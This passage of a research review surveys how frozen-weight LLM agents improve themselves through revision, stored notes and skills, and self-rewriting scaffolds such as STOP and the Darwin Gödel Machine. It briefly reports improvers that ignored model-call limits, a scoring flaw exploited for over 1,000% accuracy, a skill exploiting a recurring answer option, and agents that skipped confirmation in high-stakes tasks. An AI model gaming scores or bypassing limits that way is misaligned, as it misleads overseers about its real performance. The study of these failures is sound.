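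Lee and colleagues then told the models which criteria their last answer had failed. Claude Opus 4.1's score rose from 18.7% to 98.4% by the fifth turn, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 94.7%. But GPT-5 reached 79.0%, and the small model LLaMA-3.1-8B reached only 30.1%.

In a third version, the models saw the whole checklist but no verdict on their own answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose to 70.7% after one revision and 75.8% by the fifth turn, so much of its earlier shortfall came from not knowing what a good answer had to contain. But Lee and colleagues derived most of the checklists from reference answers, so a criterion can reveal part of the solution. The near-perfect scores therefore show that strong models can make corrections, but not how they would do if they learned only that an answer had failed. When the models saw only half of a checklist, they fixed the points they had seen and made little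 progress on the rest.

DeepSeek-R1 shows how unguided revision can stall. In its first turn, it often rechecked its steps and tried other approaches. Its reasoning then became 70% shorter, and by the third turn it mostly confirmed the answer it already had. Longer reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, but its gain from one turn to the next stayed about as small. Unguided revision worked better in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

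### Is a revision more than another attempt?

When a model revises an answer, it also gets another try at the question, and might have done just as well without seeing its draft. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested this by having five models answer each question, then either revise their answer or answer again from scratch. The researchers repeated this ten times.

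In one multiple-choice task, models had to identify which line of reasoning led to a given answer to a mathematics problem. Revising did not differ significantly from starting again for four of the five models, and was slightly worse for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On another task, guessing the star rating of a film review, all five models did worse when they revised. The prompt caused part of this decline by presenting the draft as another person's work and asking the model to agree or disagree, which encourages changes. A neutral prompt reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

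Tao and colleagues state that revision never did significantly better than a fresh attempt. Their table has one exception, on questions about the timing of events, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% with revision and 53.0% without. The pattern also held for two newer models on the multiple-choice task, where GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2% to 83.1% after revising and GPT-5-mini from 96.8% to 96.4%.

The study then tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on the multiple-choice task, with up to five passes in each of three versions. In self-revision, a model kept revising its own answer. In self-ensemble revision, it was given two independent drafts of its own before revising. In cross-model revision, it was given a draft by the other model. Each pass was measured by how much it raised the probability of the correct answer. Self-revision gained almost nothing on any pass. The other two versions sometimes produced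 a gain on the first revision, but later gains fell to about zero. In cross-model revision, GPT-4o improved once when given the work of DeepSeek-R1, which was much better at this task, but DeepSeek-R1 gained nothing from GPT-4o. The two models made different mistakes on about 30% of the questions, so each could in principle have corrected some of the other's errors.

Tao and colleagues explain these results with information theory. A model produces its draft from the question, so the draft contains no information about the answer that the question lacks. They conclude that a model cannot become less uncertain by rereading its own draft. But this argument does not account for the computation needed to find the answer. The number 8,051 determines its factors, but a draft that proposes 83 and 97 still makes the problem much easier. The argument would also apply to people, yet under the same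 rules the human participants improved from 83% to 88% on the multiple-choice task.

A model may also notice that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. The five models were roughly 3 to 21 times as likely to revise a wrong multiple-choice answer as a right one, so they noticed many of their errors. To separate noticing from fixing, Tao and colleagues told the models only whether each first answer was right or wrong. With four options, a model that drops its wrong answer and guesses among the rest will be right 33% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%. GPT-4o fixed 33%, no better than guessing, while Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B fixed only 17%, often because they kept their original answer or switched to another wrong one. For the weaker models, the signal helped mainly by keeping them from changing right answers.

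### Text that stops changing

A model that repeatedly revises a text without guidance often reaches a point where it returns the text almost unchanged. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times each and measured the share of characters changed in each round. With the model's randomness at its minimum, the first revision changed 5.9% of the text on average and the tenth changed 0.03%. Every abstract came back unchanged at least once, after 2.6 rounds on average. With normal randomness, each round's edits were about 40% as large as the previous round's, until only small changes to punctuation and phrasing remained.

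This kind of convergence means that the model, given that prompt, finds nothing more to change, but the text may still fall short of the best the model could produce. Here the prompt included instructions to leave good sentences alone and avoid unnecessary rewording, which would by themselves make the text settle sooner. A proof with an error the model can't detect would also stop changing while still being wrong, and the model might well fix the error if a reader pointed it out.

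In the same study, another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared the original, the first revision and the tenth revision of ten abstracts, and preferred the tenth every time. The average conciseness score it gave, out of 5, rose from 3.9 for the original to 4.2 for the first revision and 5.0 for the tenth. Most of this gain came after the first revision, which one would not have expected from the size of the edits. The judge did not score the rounds in between, so most of the later gain may have come in the second and third. Ten abstracts are also a small sample, the judge may favor the same style of prose as GPT-5.5, and a score of 5.0 leaves no room to show further improvement.

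### Repeated revision of code

Code gives a self-revision loop better feedback because the agent can run it. In the SWE-bench Lite experiment by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 had four rounds to fix each of 55 issues, for 1,650 runs in all. The experiment compared three feedback conditions. In the first, the agent started from scratch each round. In the second, it saw its previous fix, and in the third, it also saw which tests still failed.

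The choice of model mattered far more than the feedback. Sonnet solved 71–75% of issues and Haiku 29–38%, depending on the feedback, with an issue counted as solved only if all its tests passed. On issues with room for improvement, Sonnet raised its score in 42% of second rounds, 36% of third and 22% of fourth. For Haiku, the figures were 16%, 7% and 9%. Unlike the models that revised without an answer key, the agent rarely lowered its score, doing so in at most 2.9% of rounds.

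The kind of feedback had no detectable effect, but this is weak evidence against the idea that feedback determines how far a loop can go. The test had a statistical power of only 11%, and the researchers estimate that a reliable one would need seven to nine times as many issues. The experiment also varied what the agent was shown between rounds, while all three conditions had a verifier that stopped the loop at the first passing answer. This protected correct answers even for the agent that started from nothing each round.

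The researchers first had to repair their verifier, the program that scored fixes. When they ran the known correct fixes through it, 23 of the first 50 failed because of faults in the program. An agent that relied on it would have kept revising code that was already right.

The data on real development work come from 401 AI-assisted sessions at a software company. A session was a series of commits, or saved changes, made less than four hours apart. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the number of lines changed tended to fall over the session. On average, each commit changed about 0.77 times as many lines as the one before, so the fifth would be about a third the size of the first.

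The decline alone is not evidence of a limit from frozen weights, even though it looks like the saturation one would expect from a frozen model. The factor was 0.86 in the 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, and those human programmers could learn as they worked. A limit from frozen weights may still exist. The number of lines changed is also a poor measure of progress, since a one-line correction late in a session can matter more than all the earlier changes.

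### Where the feedback comes from

The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts revision loops by whether the feedback comes from the model itself or from outside, such as tests, other models or the environment. This distinction explains the results better than the number of rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points over five turns when it had to find its own mistakes, and 65 points when it was told which criteria it had failed. In *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026), agents using Reflexion with a perfect verifier generally kept gaining accuracy with more rounds on most of nine benchmarks.

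Outside feedback does not always lead a model to correct its errors. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites experiments in which models kept wrong answers even after receiving specific feedback from a critic that knew the right ones. A model can also make progress without outside feedback on problems where checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of gains from repeated self-revision. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems with publicly available models. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) uses a similar loop. The model writes a proof, lists its errors, unjustified claims and missing cases, and revises it until it passes the model's own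 check several times. According to that paper, this loop can do far better than a single attempt or the best of many attempts. One reason is that a model can use up its reasoning budget finding a promising approach before completing the proof. A revision gives it a new budget and a partial proof to start from. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), Aletheia, an agent based on Google's Gemini Deep Think with separate components for writing, checking and revising proofs, has extended such work to research mathematics.

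A loop that depends on outside feedback makes progress only while the feedback contains something new. An agent that fixes one failing test and then sees a different test fail learns something in each round. Once every test passes, the agent learns nothing more from running them, even if the program still has faults that no test covers. It can write more tests, but then it has to rely on the model's judgment of what the program should do.

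## Accumulated notes and skill libraries

An agent that only revises its answers starts every task from scratch. If it also writes down what it learns, it can use those notes in later tasks, and its gains could build on one another. Agents improve this way on some tasks, but their lessons often fail to carry over to new ones, and part of the gain may be achievable without experience.

### From one run to the next

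The scaffold records a run, including the model's actions and their results. The model reads the record and extracts something reusable, such as a lesson in words or a piece of working code. The scaffold stores this under a short description. When a new task arrives, the scaffold retrieves the best-matching entries and adds them to the prompt. The model then follows the lesson or runs the code.

ExpeL (2024) stored lessons in words. It compared failed runs with successful ones to derive rules that apply across tasks (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*). Voyager (2023), which plays Minecraft, stored programs instead. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lists Voyager among systems that grow a library of skills while the model stays frozen.

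Gains from a library of code could compound, because programs can call other programs. Suppose an agent has ten basic skills, each a program of ten actions. A new skill that calls all ten carries out 100 actions, but the model writes only ten lines. A skill that calls ten skills of that size carries out 1,000 actions and also takes only ten lines to write. A model that can write only about ten correct lines at a time could therefore complete tasks too long for it to write out in full.

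Building complex skills from basic ones works only if the basic skills are reliable. If each one succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, a skill that needs ten of them succeeds 60% of the time, and a skill that needs a hundred succeeds 0.6% of the time. If each succeeds 99.9% of the time, the skill that needs a hundred succeeds 90% of the time. The agent therefore has to test each skill thoroughly before building on it.

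Lessons written in words can fail in more ways. The model may draw the wrong conclusion from a run. The scaffold may not retrieve the right entry, or the model may ignore or misapply it. A new lesson may also make the agent worse at something it could already do.

### Keeping notes intact as they grow

Notes can also get worse as they accumulate. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which the model rewrote all its notes at every step. By step 60 the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes.

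The ACE method keeps its notes as a list of short, separate entries. In one role, the model attempts a task and marks which entries helped or misled it. In a second, it reads the record of the attempt and extracts lessons. In a third, it turns those lessons into new entries or corrections. Ordinary software then merges these into the list and removes near-duplicates, so the model never rewrites the whole list.

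Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated applications such as email. The same frozen model, DeepSeek-V3.1, filled all three roles, so it had no help from a stronger model. The model's average score on held-out tasks rose from 42.4% to 59.4% when it was given the correct answers to the training tasks. It still reached 57.2% when it was given only the results of running its code.

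The gains depended on reliable feedback. On two tests of financial analysis, ACE raised the average score from 69.1% to 81.9% when it had correct answers to learn from. When the agent had to update its notes during the test without correct answers, its score on one of the two fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. Without errors from running code to reveal its mistakes, the model could record a false belief and then rely on it.

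Most of the AppWorld gain came from the first pass through the training tasks, which added 14.4 points. Up to four more passes added another 2.6. The gains leveled off rather than compounding, as one would expect when an agent repeats the same tasks. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a later system that also revises the procedure for writing notes. It reportedly reaches a higher accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer runs. If an agent could keep reducing the number of runs it needs to learn, its gains would compound, but this comparison covers a single improvement and measures accuracy on the training tasks.

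### How much of the gain comes from experience

An agent's score may rise after it studies its own runs even if it learned nothing from them. These methods often involve generating several versions of the notes and keeping the one that scores best, and this selection alone could raise the score.

Mitra and Saluja (2026), in *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights*, tried to separate the two effects. Their agent used Qwen3.5-9B, a frozen model with 9 billion weights. A larger teacher model wrote notes for the agent, tested them on separate cases, and kept the changes that raised the score. In one condition, the teacher read records of the agent's failures. In the other, a matched search, the teacher saw a fixed sentence instead of the records, but the procedure, budget limits, and access to scores were the same.

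The main test consisted of 2,997 customer-service decisions, such as whether to change an address at once or ask the customer first. The agent got 70.3% right with no added notes, 76.8% with notes from the matched search, and 80.9% with notes based on its failures. The search therefore produced about 60% of the total gain without using any failures. Reading the failures added 4.0 points (calculated before rounding), with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 5.7. Mitra and Saluja had said in advance that they would consider a 5-point gain worthwhile. If they had compared the final notes only with no notes, the failures would have seemed 2.6 times as valuable because they would have been credited with the whole gain.

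In both conditions, the teacher was given the rules the agent was supposed to follow. The experiment therefore measures how well a teacher can phrase a known rule for a small model. It does not show whether the teacher could have discovered the rule from failures.

The gain disappeared in full conversations. Over 114 customer-service tasks with four trials each, the agent succeeded 82.9% of the time without the notes and 81.6% with them. Without the notes, the agent changed a customer's items before the address in six conversations. The notes eliminated this mistake, but the success rate did not measurably rise.

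Mitra and Saluja also screened individual lessons by switching each one on and off at random. On the customer-service decisions, two of 12 lessons passed, but no one has tested those two on new data. Four lessons that pushed the agent to ask or confirm again did not pass, because each did harm in at least one kind of decision.

On a second benchmark, which tests whether agents call software functions correctly, none of the eight lessons written from failures passed the screen. One lesson from the matched search passed with an estimated gain of 4.9 points, but its estimated effect on held-out tasks was −0.3 points, with an interval from −3.7 to +3.1. A lesson may pass such a screen by luck, so its gain will probably shrink on new tasks.

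The agent scored 4.5 points higher with a neutral note than with no note, a larger gain than either set of lessons produced. The neutral note stated only that the agent could call functions and should handle each request as needed. Mitra and Saluja treat this result as exploratory because they did not correct for multiple comparisons, but it suggests that some of the benefit of a learned note may come from having any note at all.

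The benchmark was also faulty. Two model-based reviewers flagged 146 of the 240 held-out items as defective, almost always because the scorer would reject a correct response. On the remaining items, the model scored about 6 points lower with either set of lessons than with none, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction. The neutral note's advantage shrank to 3.4 points, and its interval included zero.

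Mitra and Saluja's intervals allow for the lessons having an effect of a few points either way in full conversations, so they do not claim that there is no effect. They limit their conclusions to one small agent, two benchmarks and one family of teacher models.

Inheriting earlier work may help even when the feedback on it adds little. Bai and colleagues had a frozen model write control programs for a simulated two-armed robot. In all eight comparisons, revising the previous program gave a better result than writing a new one. In three further campaigns, the model inherited the old program without the feedback from its test runs, and most of the advantage remained. But when the model could write several new programs and keep the best, revision won only five of eight comparisons, a result at least that good being 36% likely if each method had an equal chance of winning.

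### How widely frontier agents differ

Stronger models can gain much more than weaker ones from what they store. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had eight models play chess against Stockfish, a chess program whose strength they limited. After each round of training games, each model studied its games and revised its files of notes, strategies and Python tools. Every new game began with an empty conversation, so the model could carry over only these files. The researchers measured progress over 20 rounds using test games that the models never studied.

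In the harder version of the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rose from 37.5% to an average of 73.3% over the last five checkpoints, and Claude Opus 5 rose from 25.0% to 66.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol started near zero and reached 36.9%. Several other models stayed near their starting scores, and a few declined, though all had the same opportunities to learn.

The agents also differed in how much their learning cost. Averaged over the board games chess, Go and Hex, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 points per $1,000 before its progress levelled off. Claude Opus 5 gained 233, Claude Fable 5 gained 57, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained 14. The ranking did not hold for every game. In NetHack, a long dungeon-exploration game, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell from about 570 to 420 over 40 rounds, while Claude Opus 5.5's rose from about 2,000 to 6,000.

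In one run, Claude Fable 5 wrote its own chess engine, a program that looks ahead to choose moves. After a game in which its king came under attack, it added a search for moves to get the king out of check. After failing to win from winning positions, it changed how the engine valued repeated positions, which can lead to a draw. It also gave the engine more time in endgames. Every later game started with these improvements, much as agents can build up skills and tools during ARC-AGI-3 games.

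The agent played chess far better than it had at the start because its model wrote a program to calculate moves, although the model itself did not become better at chess. An agent can therefore improve greatly with frozen weights when its model can turn part of a task into code. But Singh and colleagues did not separate how much of the gain came from experience and how much came from the computing time spent on the tools. The model might have written much of the same engine without playing any games.

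Many of the weaker agents barely used their files. According to a judge model given records of which files the agents had opened and run, GPT-5.6 Luna did not use its files on about 98% of the chess moves where they were relevant. The figure was about 87% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and only 2–6% for the agents that improved most. When the agents that used their files on nearly every move made mistakes, they were using a relevant file 83–99% of the time. In those cases, either the file was not good enough or the agent applied it badly.

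These runs offer little evidence that gains compound. In the harder chess test, GPT-5.6 Sol's score peaked at checkpoint 12 and Claude Opus 4.8's at checkpoint 5, although both runs continued to checkpoint 20. The researchers estimated when progress levelled off by fitting a curve that must eventually flatten, so the fit cannot show whether the gains would have compounded. Gains against stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent, with exceptions such as Hex, where GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 28.1% to 78.1%.

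### Lessons that work only where the agent learned them

Zhao and colleagues tested a harder setting, in which agents could learn only from failed runs and the scaffold gave them no feedback on whether they had succeeded. They gave ten models, from the small Qwen3.5-4B to GPT-5.6 Sol, tasks that each model had already failed three times. Three methods stored the results as notes, skills or guidance for later runs.

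The agents could often solve some of the original tasks after updating their stored material. They improved little on held-out tasks, and sometimes got worse. Extending the process to 800 tasks for three of the models did not produce lasting improvement.

Many of the lessons were wrong. When the researchers reviewed updates by hand, they found that the agent had misidentified the cause of a failure in 25–53% of them, depending on the model, method and benchmark. In others, the agent had turned a sound observation into an overly broad rule. For example, one agent correctly noted that it should go back before starting a new search, but stored this as a rule to go back from every results page.

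Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons they had verified as correct, and the agents repaired slightly more of the original tasks. But in four of five tests, the final score on held-out tasks was no better than with no lessons. The correct lessons were still too closely tied to the steps of the original task.

Qwen3.5-27B improved much more on held-out tasks when it learned from successful runs than when it learned from failed ones, even when it received the official verdicts on the failures. The agent can copy a complete procedure from a successful run, but a failed run may rule out only one of many approaches.

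An agent can also store a rule that raises its score for the wrong reason. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) describe a skill written for a multiple-choice mathematics test in which one answer option recurred and was always correct. The skill raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 11.2% to 71.5% on the 53 questions with that option, but lowered it from 52.7% to 43.7% on the other 71. Average accuracy over all 124 questions rose from 35% to 56%, so the agent appeared to have improved greatly even on held-out questions.

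Other skills worked only with the model an agent had written them for. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a skill optimised for Qwen3.5-9B, and the model's score on questions that require combining facts from supplied text fell from 62.0% to 13.6%. The correct answer still appeared in 74.1% of its responses, but the skill led the model to fill the answer field with a worksheet of facts.

Gains from notes can also overlap with gains from the rest of the scaffold. With a minimal scaffold, adding an 18-word skill for giving the shortest possible answer raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on reading questions by 66.2 points. With a scaffold that already enforced the answer format and returned errors, the same skill added only 2.2 points. The skill and the fuller scaffold mostly fixed the same problem, so their gains did not compound.

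New lessons may also make agents worse at things they could already do. Mitra and Saluja cite a study in which all 16 agents that had revised themselves failed some tasks they could previously solve, and another in which a coding agent forgot earlier types of task as it adapted to new ones. In a third, memories of harmless sessions led agents to skip confirmation in later high-stakes tasks. Some of the apparent forgetting may be due to chance, because these studies reported no significance tests. In published results on the customer-service benchmark, the verdict on 33–55% of tasks changed at least once across four identical trials.

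### A weak model or a weak method?

One explanation for these failures is that small models are poor at learning from experience. Mitra and Saluja's agent used a 9-billion-parameter model. In the chess experiment, the same procedure helped some models a great deal and others not at all. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol misattributed failures 5–8 percentage points less often than Qwen3.5-27B did with the same method.

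Strong models also write poor skills, so model strength cannot be the whole explanation. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested skills on 87 professional tasks in fields such as science, finance and software. Human-written skills raised the average success rate across 18 model-scaffold combinations from 33.9% to 50.5%. When three frontier agents were asked to write their own skills before solving the tasks, they scored lower than with no skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human-written skills raised the same agents' scores by 18 to 25 points.

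These models could therefore use good skills but could not write equally good ones. Sometimes the agent never found the skills it had written, sometimes writing them took effort away from the task, and sometimes the skills were wrong but written with confidence. But the agents wrote them before attempting the tasks, so the results are only weak evidence about learning from experience. The human-written skills may also help less in ordinary use, because most evidence for skills comes from tests in which someone has already picked the right skill for the task (*SkillBuffBench*, 2026).

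A model may not be able to match the gain from human-written skills by itself, because a skill can contain knowledge that the model lacks. Jin and colleagues demonstrated this with a test of obscure facts, in which notes based on Qwen3.5-9B's training examples raised its accuracy only from 5.0% to 6.3%. Accuracy reached 60.0% when the agent had a short human-written skill with an instruction to request missing facts and the scaffold supplied relevant passages. It reached 72.0% when every question came with passages.

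Another experiment tested whether a stronger model would write better skills. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote skills for Qwen3.5-9B using two methods. On tasks that required following written procedures, one method now beat a short human-written skill by 5.4 points, but the other did 6.1 points worse than when the small model had written the skill. The stronger author made no difference on the factual questions.

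The kind of task may matter as much as the model or the method. Every chess game follows the same rules, and the agents' saved files were relevant to about 98% of moves. In customer service or web navigation, a lesson from one case may not apply to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 37 points in chess from the files it inherited. But when Zhao and colleagues tested its verified lessons in three environments, the lessons did not raise its final held-out score in at least two of them.

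A frontier model's notes may not help much unless the task has reusable structure and the feedback is clear. Singh and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the benefit comes from experience by giving agents the same budget to revise their files but no feedback from the games.

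## Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

A coding agent that edits its own scaffold changes the software it uses to make edits, so an edit that makes it a better programmer may also improve its next edit to itself. In the simple model of compounding, the ratio r of each gain to the previous one is most likely to reach 1 in this case.

A series of rewrites can raise an agent's score even if the improver, meaning whatever proposes the edits, never gets better at proposing them. Gains add up because each round starts from the best version so far. In the robot experiments by Bai and colleagues, the control program changed from round to round while the model, prompts and tools that revised it stayed the same. To show that an improver has improved, an experiment has to give the old and new improvers the same starting program and budget, and compare how much each one raises the program's score.

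### STOP: an improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) built an early version of this loop in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. Their improver is a short Python program that takes a solution (also a program), a function that scores solutions, and a language model. The researchers wrote the first improver, called the seed improver. It sends the model the solution and a description of how it is scored, requests several better versions, scores each, and returns the best.

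An improver can have a score too. It tries to improve one solution for each of several tasks, and its score is the average result:

û(I) = average over tasks of u(I(u, s, L)).

Since the improver is a program and û is a score, the improver can work on its own code:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L).

The seed improver produces a second improver, which produces a third, and so on. The prompts in these rounds contain the improver's code but not the tasks, so the model cannot tailor the improver directly to those tasks.

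The main test used strings of ten bits. Each string's label depended on whether the number of ones in certain unknown positions was odd or even, and some labels were wrong. A solution had to work out the rule and label new strings. With GPT-4 as the base model, the average score on new instances rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. GPT-4 rewrote the seed improver to use standard search methods. One later version kept the three best solutions found so far and sometimes sampled from the model with more randomness to find new ones.

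With GPT-3.5, the same loop lowered the average score, and only 3 of 25 runs gained 3% or more. Its ideas were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. Some of its improvers replaced random pieces of text, which did little harm to a short solution but broke the improver's own code. Others returned their input unchanged, which stopped any further progress. With Mixtral, an openly available model, the score also fell, but more slowly, partly because most of its edits were small and harmless.

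Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better GPT-4 improvers after four rounds and compared it with the seed improver on five new tasks, starting both from the same solutions. The later improver scored higher on all five. On one task, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, the seed improver raised the score from 0% to 21.2% and the later one raised it to 75.1%. On another, assigning facilities to locations, the seed improver raised the score from 20.4% to 20.6% and the later one raised it to 22.1%. These results are evidence that the later improver had become better at improving programs, but the researchers had picked it for its good performance, and the tasks did not measure how well it improves improvers. As they note, an improver that does better on tasks may be no better at optimizing itself.

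When the researchers did not strictly enforce the limits on model calls, improvers that ignored the limits scored higher, so the loop selected them. A flaw in one scoring function also let a program score over 1,000% accuracy. Rising scores can therefore come from extra model calls or a flawed scoring function as well as from a better improver.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so one bad rewrite can spoil all the later ones. The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps an archive of every working version. The archive starts with one coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system then creates each new agent in four steps.

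First, the system picks a parent from the archive. An agent that solves a share α of the test tasks and already has n working children gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

and its chance of selection is proportional to w. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. After nine working children its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves 20%. Strong agents therefore get the most attention at first, but weak ones always keep some chance.

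Second, the parent edits its own code. OpenAI's o1 model reads the record of a task the parent failed, together with the official tests, and describes one general improvement, which the parent then implements as an ordinary programming task. Third, the new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, and if it shows that it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, the most promising agents attempt a further 140. Fourth, the system adds the agent to the archive if it runs and can edit code, even if it scores below its parent. The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored below their own parents.

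After 80 iterations, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench tasks that people had checked were solvable. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Selecting agents on a few dozen tasks probably inflated the gain on those tasks. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Among openly available agents whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, the best was designed by people and scored 51.0% on the same SWE-bench tasks.

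Many of the edits were sensible engineering, such as letting the agent view and replace parts of a file, take account of its earlier attempts, and have a model choose among several new ones. The better agents generally cost more to run, so some of the gain may come from spending more on each task.

The improvements often worked with other models. The SWE-bench run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original's score. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot transferred less well. It raised SWE-bench scores from 20.0% to 24.5% and added only 1.3 and 1.2 points on Polyglot with two Claude models, or about three tasks each. An agent evolved on Python exercises alone did about as well in the other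 languages as one evolved on all six.

### What the ablations show about compounding

Zhang and colleagues reran the search with parts switched off. In one version, the original agent made every edit, as in ADAS, an earlier system in which a fixed agent designs other agents. In another, the system kept only the latest working agent. In a third, it kept the archive but always picked the best agent as the parent.

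| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The run in which the original agent made every edit is the most direct evidence on whether gains compound. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. About 60% of the improvement therefore required a growing stock of better agents to edit, but not a better agent to edit them. Self-modification may explain the rest. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made the edits, which suggests that self-modification helped.

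The full system cost about $22,000 on SWE-bench and the version with a fixed improver about $10,000, or roughly $730 and $530 per point gained, so the experiment does not show that self-modification made gains cheaper. But the fixed improver would not necessarily have reached 50% with more money, since its gains tapered off early. Part of the full system's extra cost probably went on testing, because more of its agents worked well enough to take the longer tests.

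Chance may also explain some of the difference. The full system averaged 40.7% over three runs on Polyglot, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the paper gives only one score for each ablation. Even a real 10-point advantage could come from an improver that got better once, early in the run, rather than from compounding.

Without the archive, self-modification achieved almost nothing. An agent that makes a harmful edit and has no archive must repair itself with a damaged scaffold. Always building on the best agent in the archive lowered performance about as much as keeping the improver fixed. The exploration rules, which people wrote and the agent could not edit, therefore mattered about as much as the agent's ability to modify itself.

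### Better evidence or a better editor

Giving the editor better information can increase a loop's gains. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mendel Gödel Machine* that earlier systems based each edit on one failed attempt. Their system can also show the agent its attempts at two different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task, which is often informative because the other agent may have succeeded. With the frozen model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the system's score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%, and the resulting scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

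Liu and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a failed task depends on ten parts of the scaffold, two of them faulty. An editor that picks one of the ten at random has a 20% chance of finding a faulty part. If a second failed task shares only four of those parts, including both faulty ones, the chance rises to 50%. The editor has fewer parts to choose from but is no more skilled. In this model the scaffold has a fixed best version, so progress speeds up and then stops when no faults remain. A high final score on Polyglot therefore doesn't show whether the later agents had become better editors.

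Another successor, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), lets the agent edit more of the improvement process. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step in which o1 decides what to improve is fixed. Also, an agent that does better on the benchmark can be expected to edit itself better only if the benchmark consists of coding. There is no reason to expect an agent that gets better at writing poetry to get better at changing its own code. *Hyperagents* therefore puts the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes changes into one program, all of which the agent can rewrite.

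On Polyglot, an editable improver brought gains comparable to those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, so it gave no clear advantage in coding. The evidence for it is stronger when agents move to a new subject. The researchers evolved agents on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then had them create agents for grading Olympiad mathematics. The evolved agents remained effective at this, and nearly all of the benefit came from the transferred improver rather than the transferred task-solver. The improvers had added features useful in any subject, such as a lasting memory and a record of past performance. The researchers conclude that the improvement process got better, but state that they have not established self-accelerating progress.

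### Testing old and new improvers from the same start

AIDE², the system in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for tasks such as training a model, with a fixed amount of money for each task. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's scaffold and keeps a rewrite only if it raises the grade on data hidden from the research agent. Because the budget is fixed, a rewrite cannot raise the grade by spending more.

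In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A production agent that people had developed over two years scored 0.749. On four other benchmarks not used for selection, the final agent matched or beat the production agent, though the version from step 47 beat the final one on two of them. Much of the change was in how the agent used its budget. The new scaffold spread its attempts over five strategies instead of always refining the best solution, and it sent the model short summaries instead of the full history. Its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter, which can leave money for more attempts.

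Throughout this run, the production agent did the rewriting. The research agent got better, but its improved versions worked only on the test tasks. The seven gains therefore came from inheriting a better starting point. The loop accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, with no sign that improvements were becoming easier to find.

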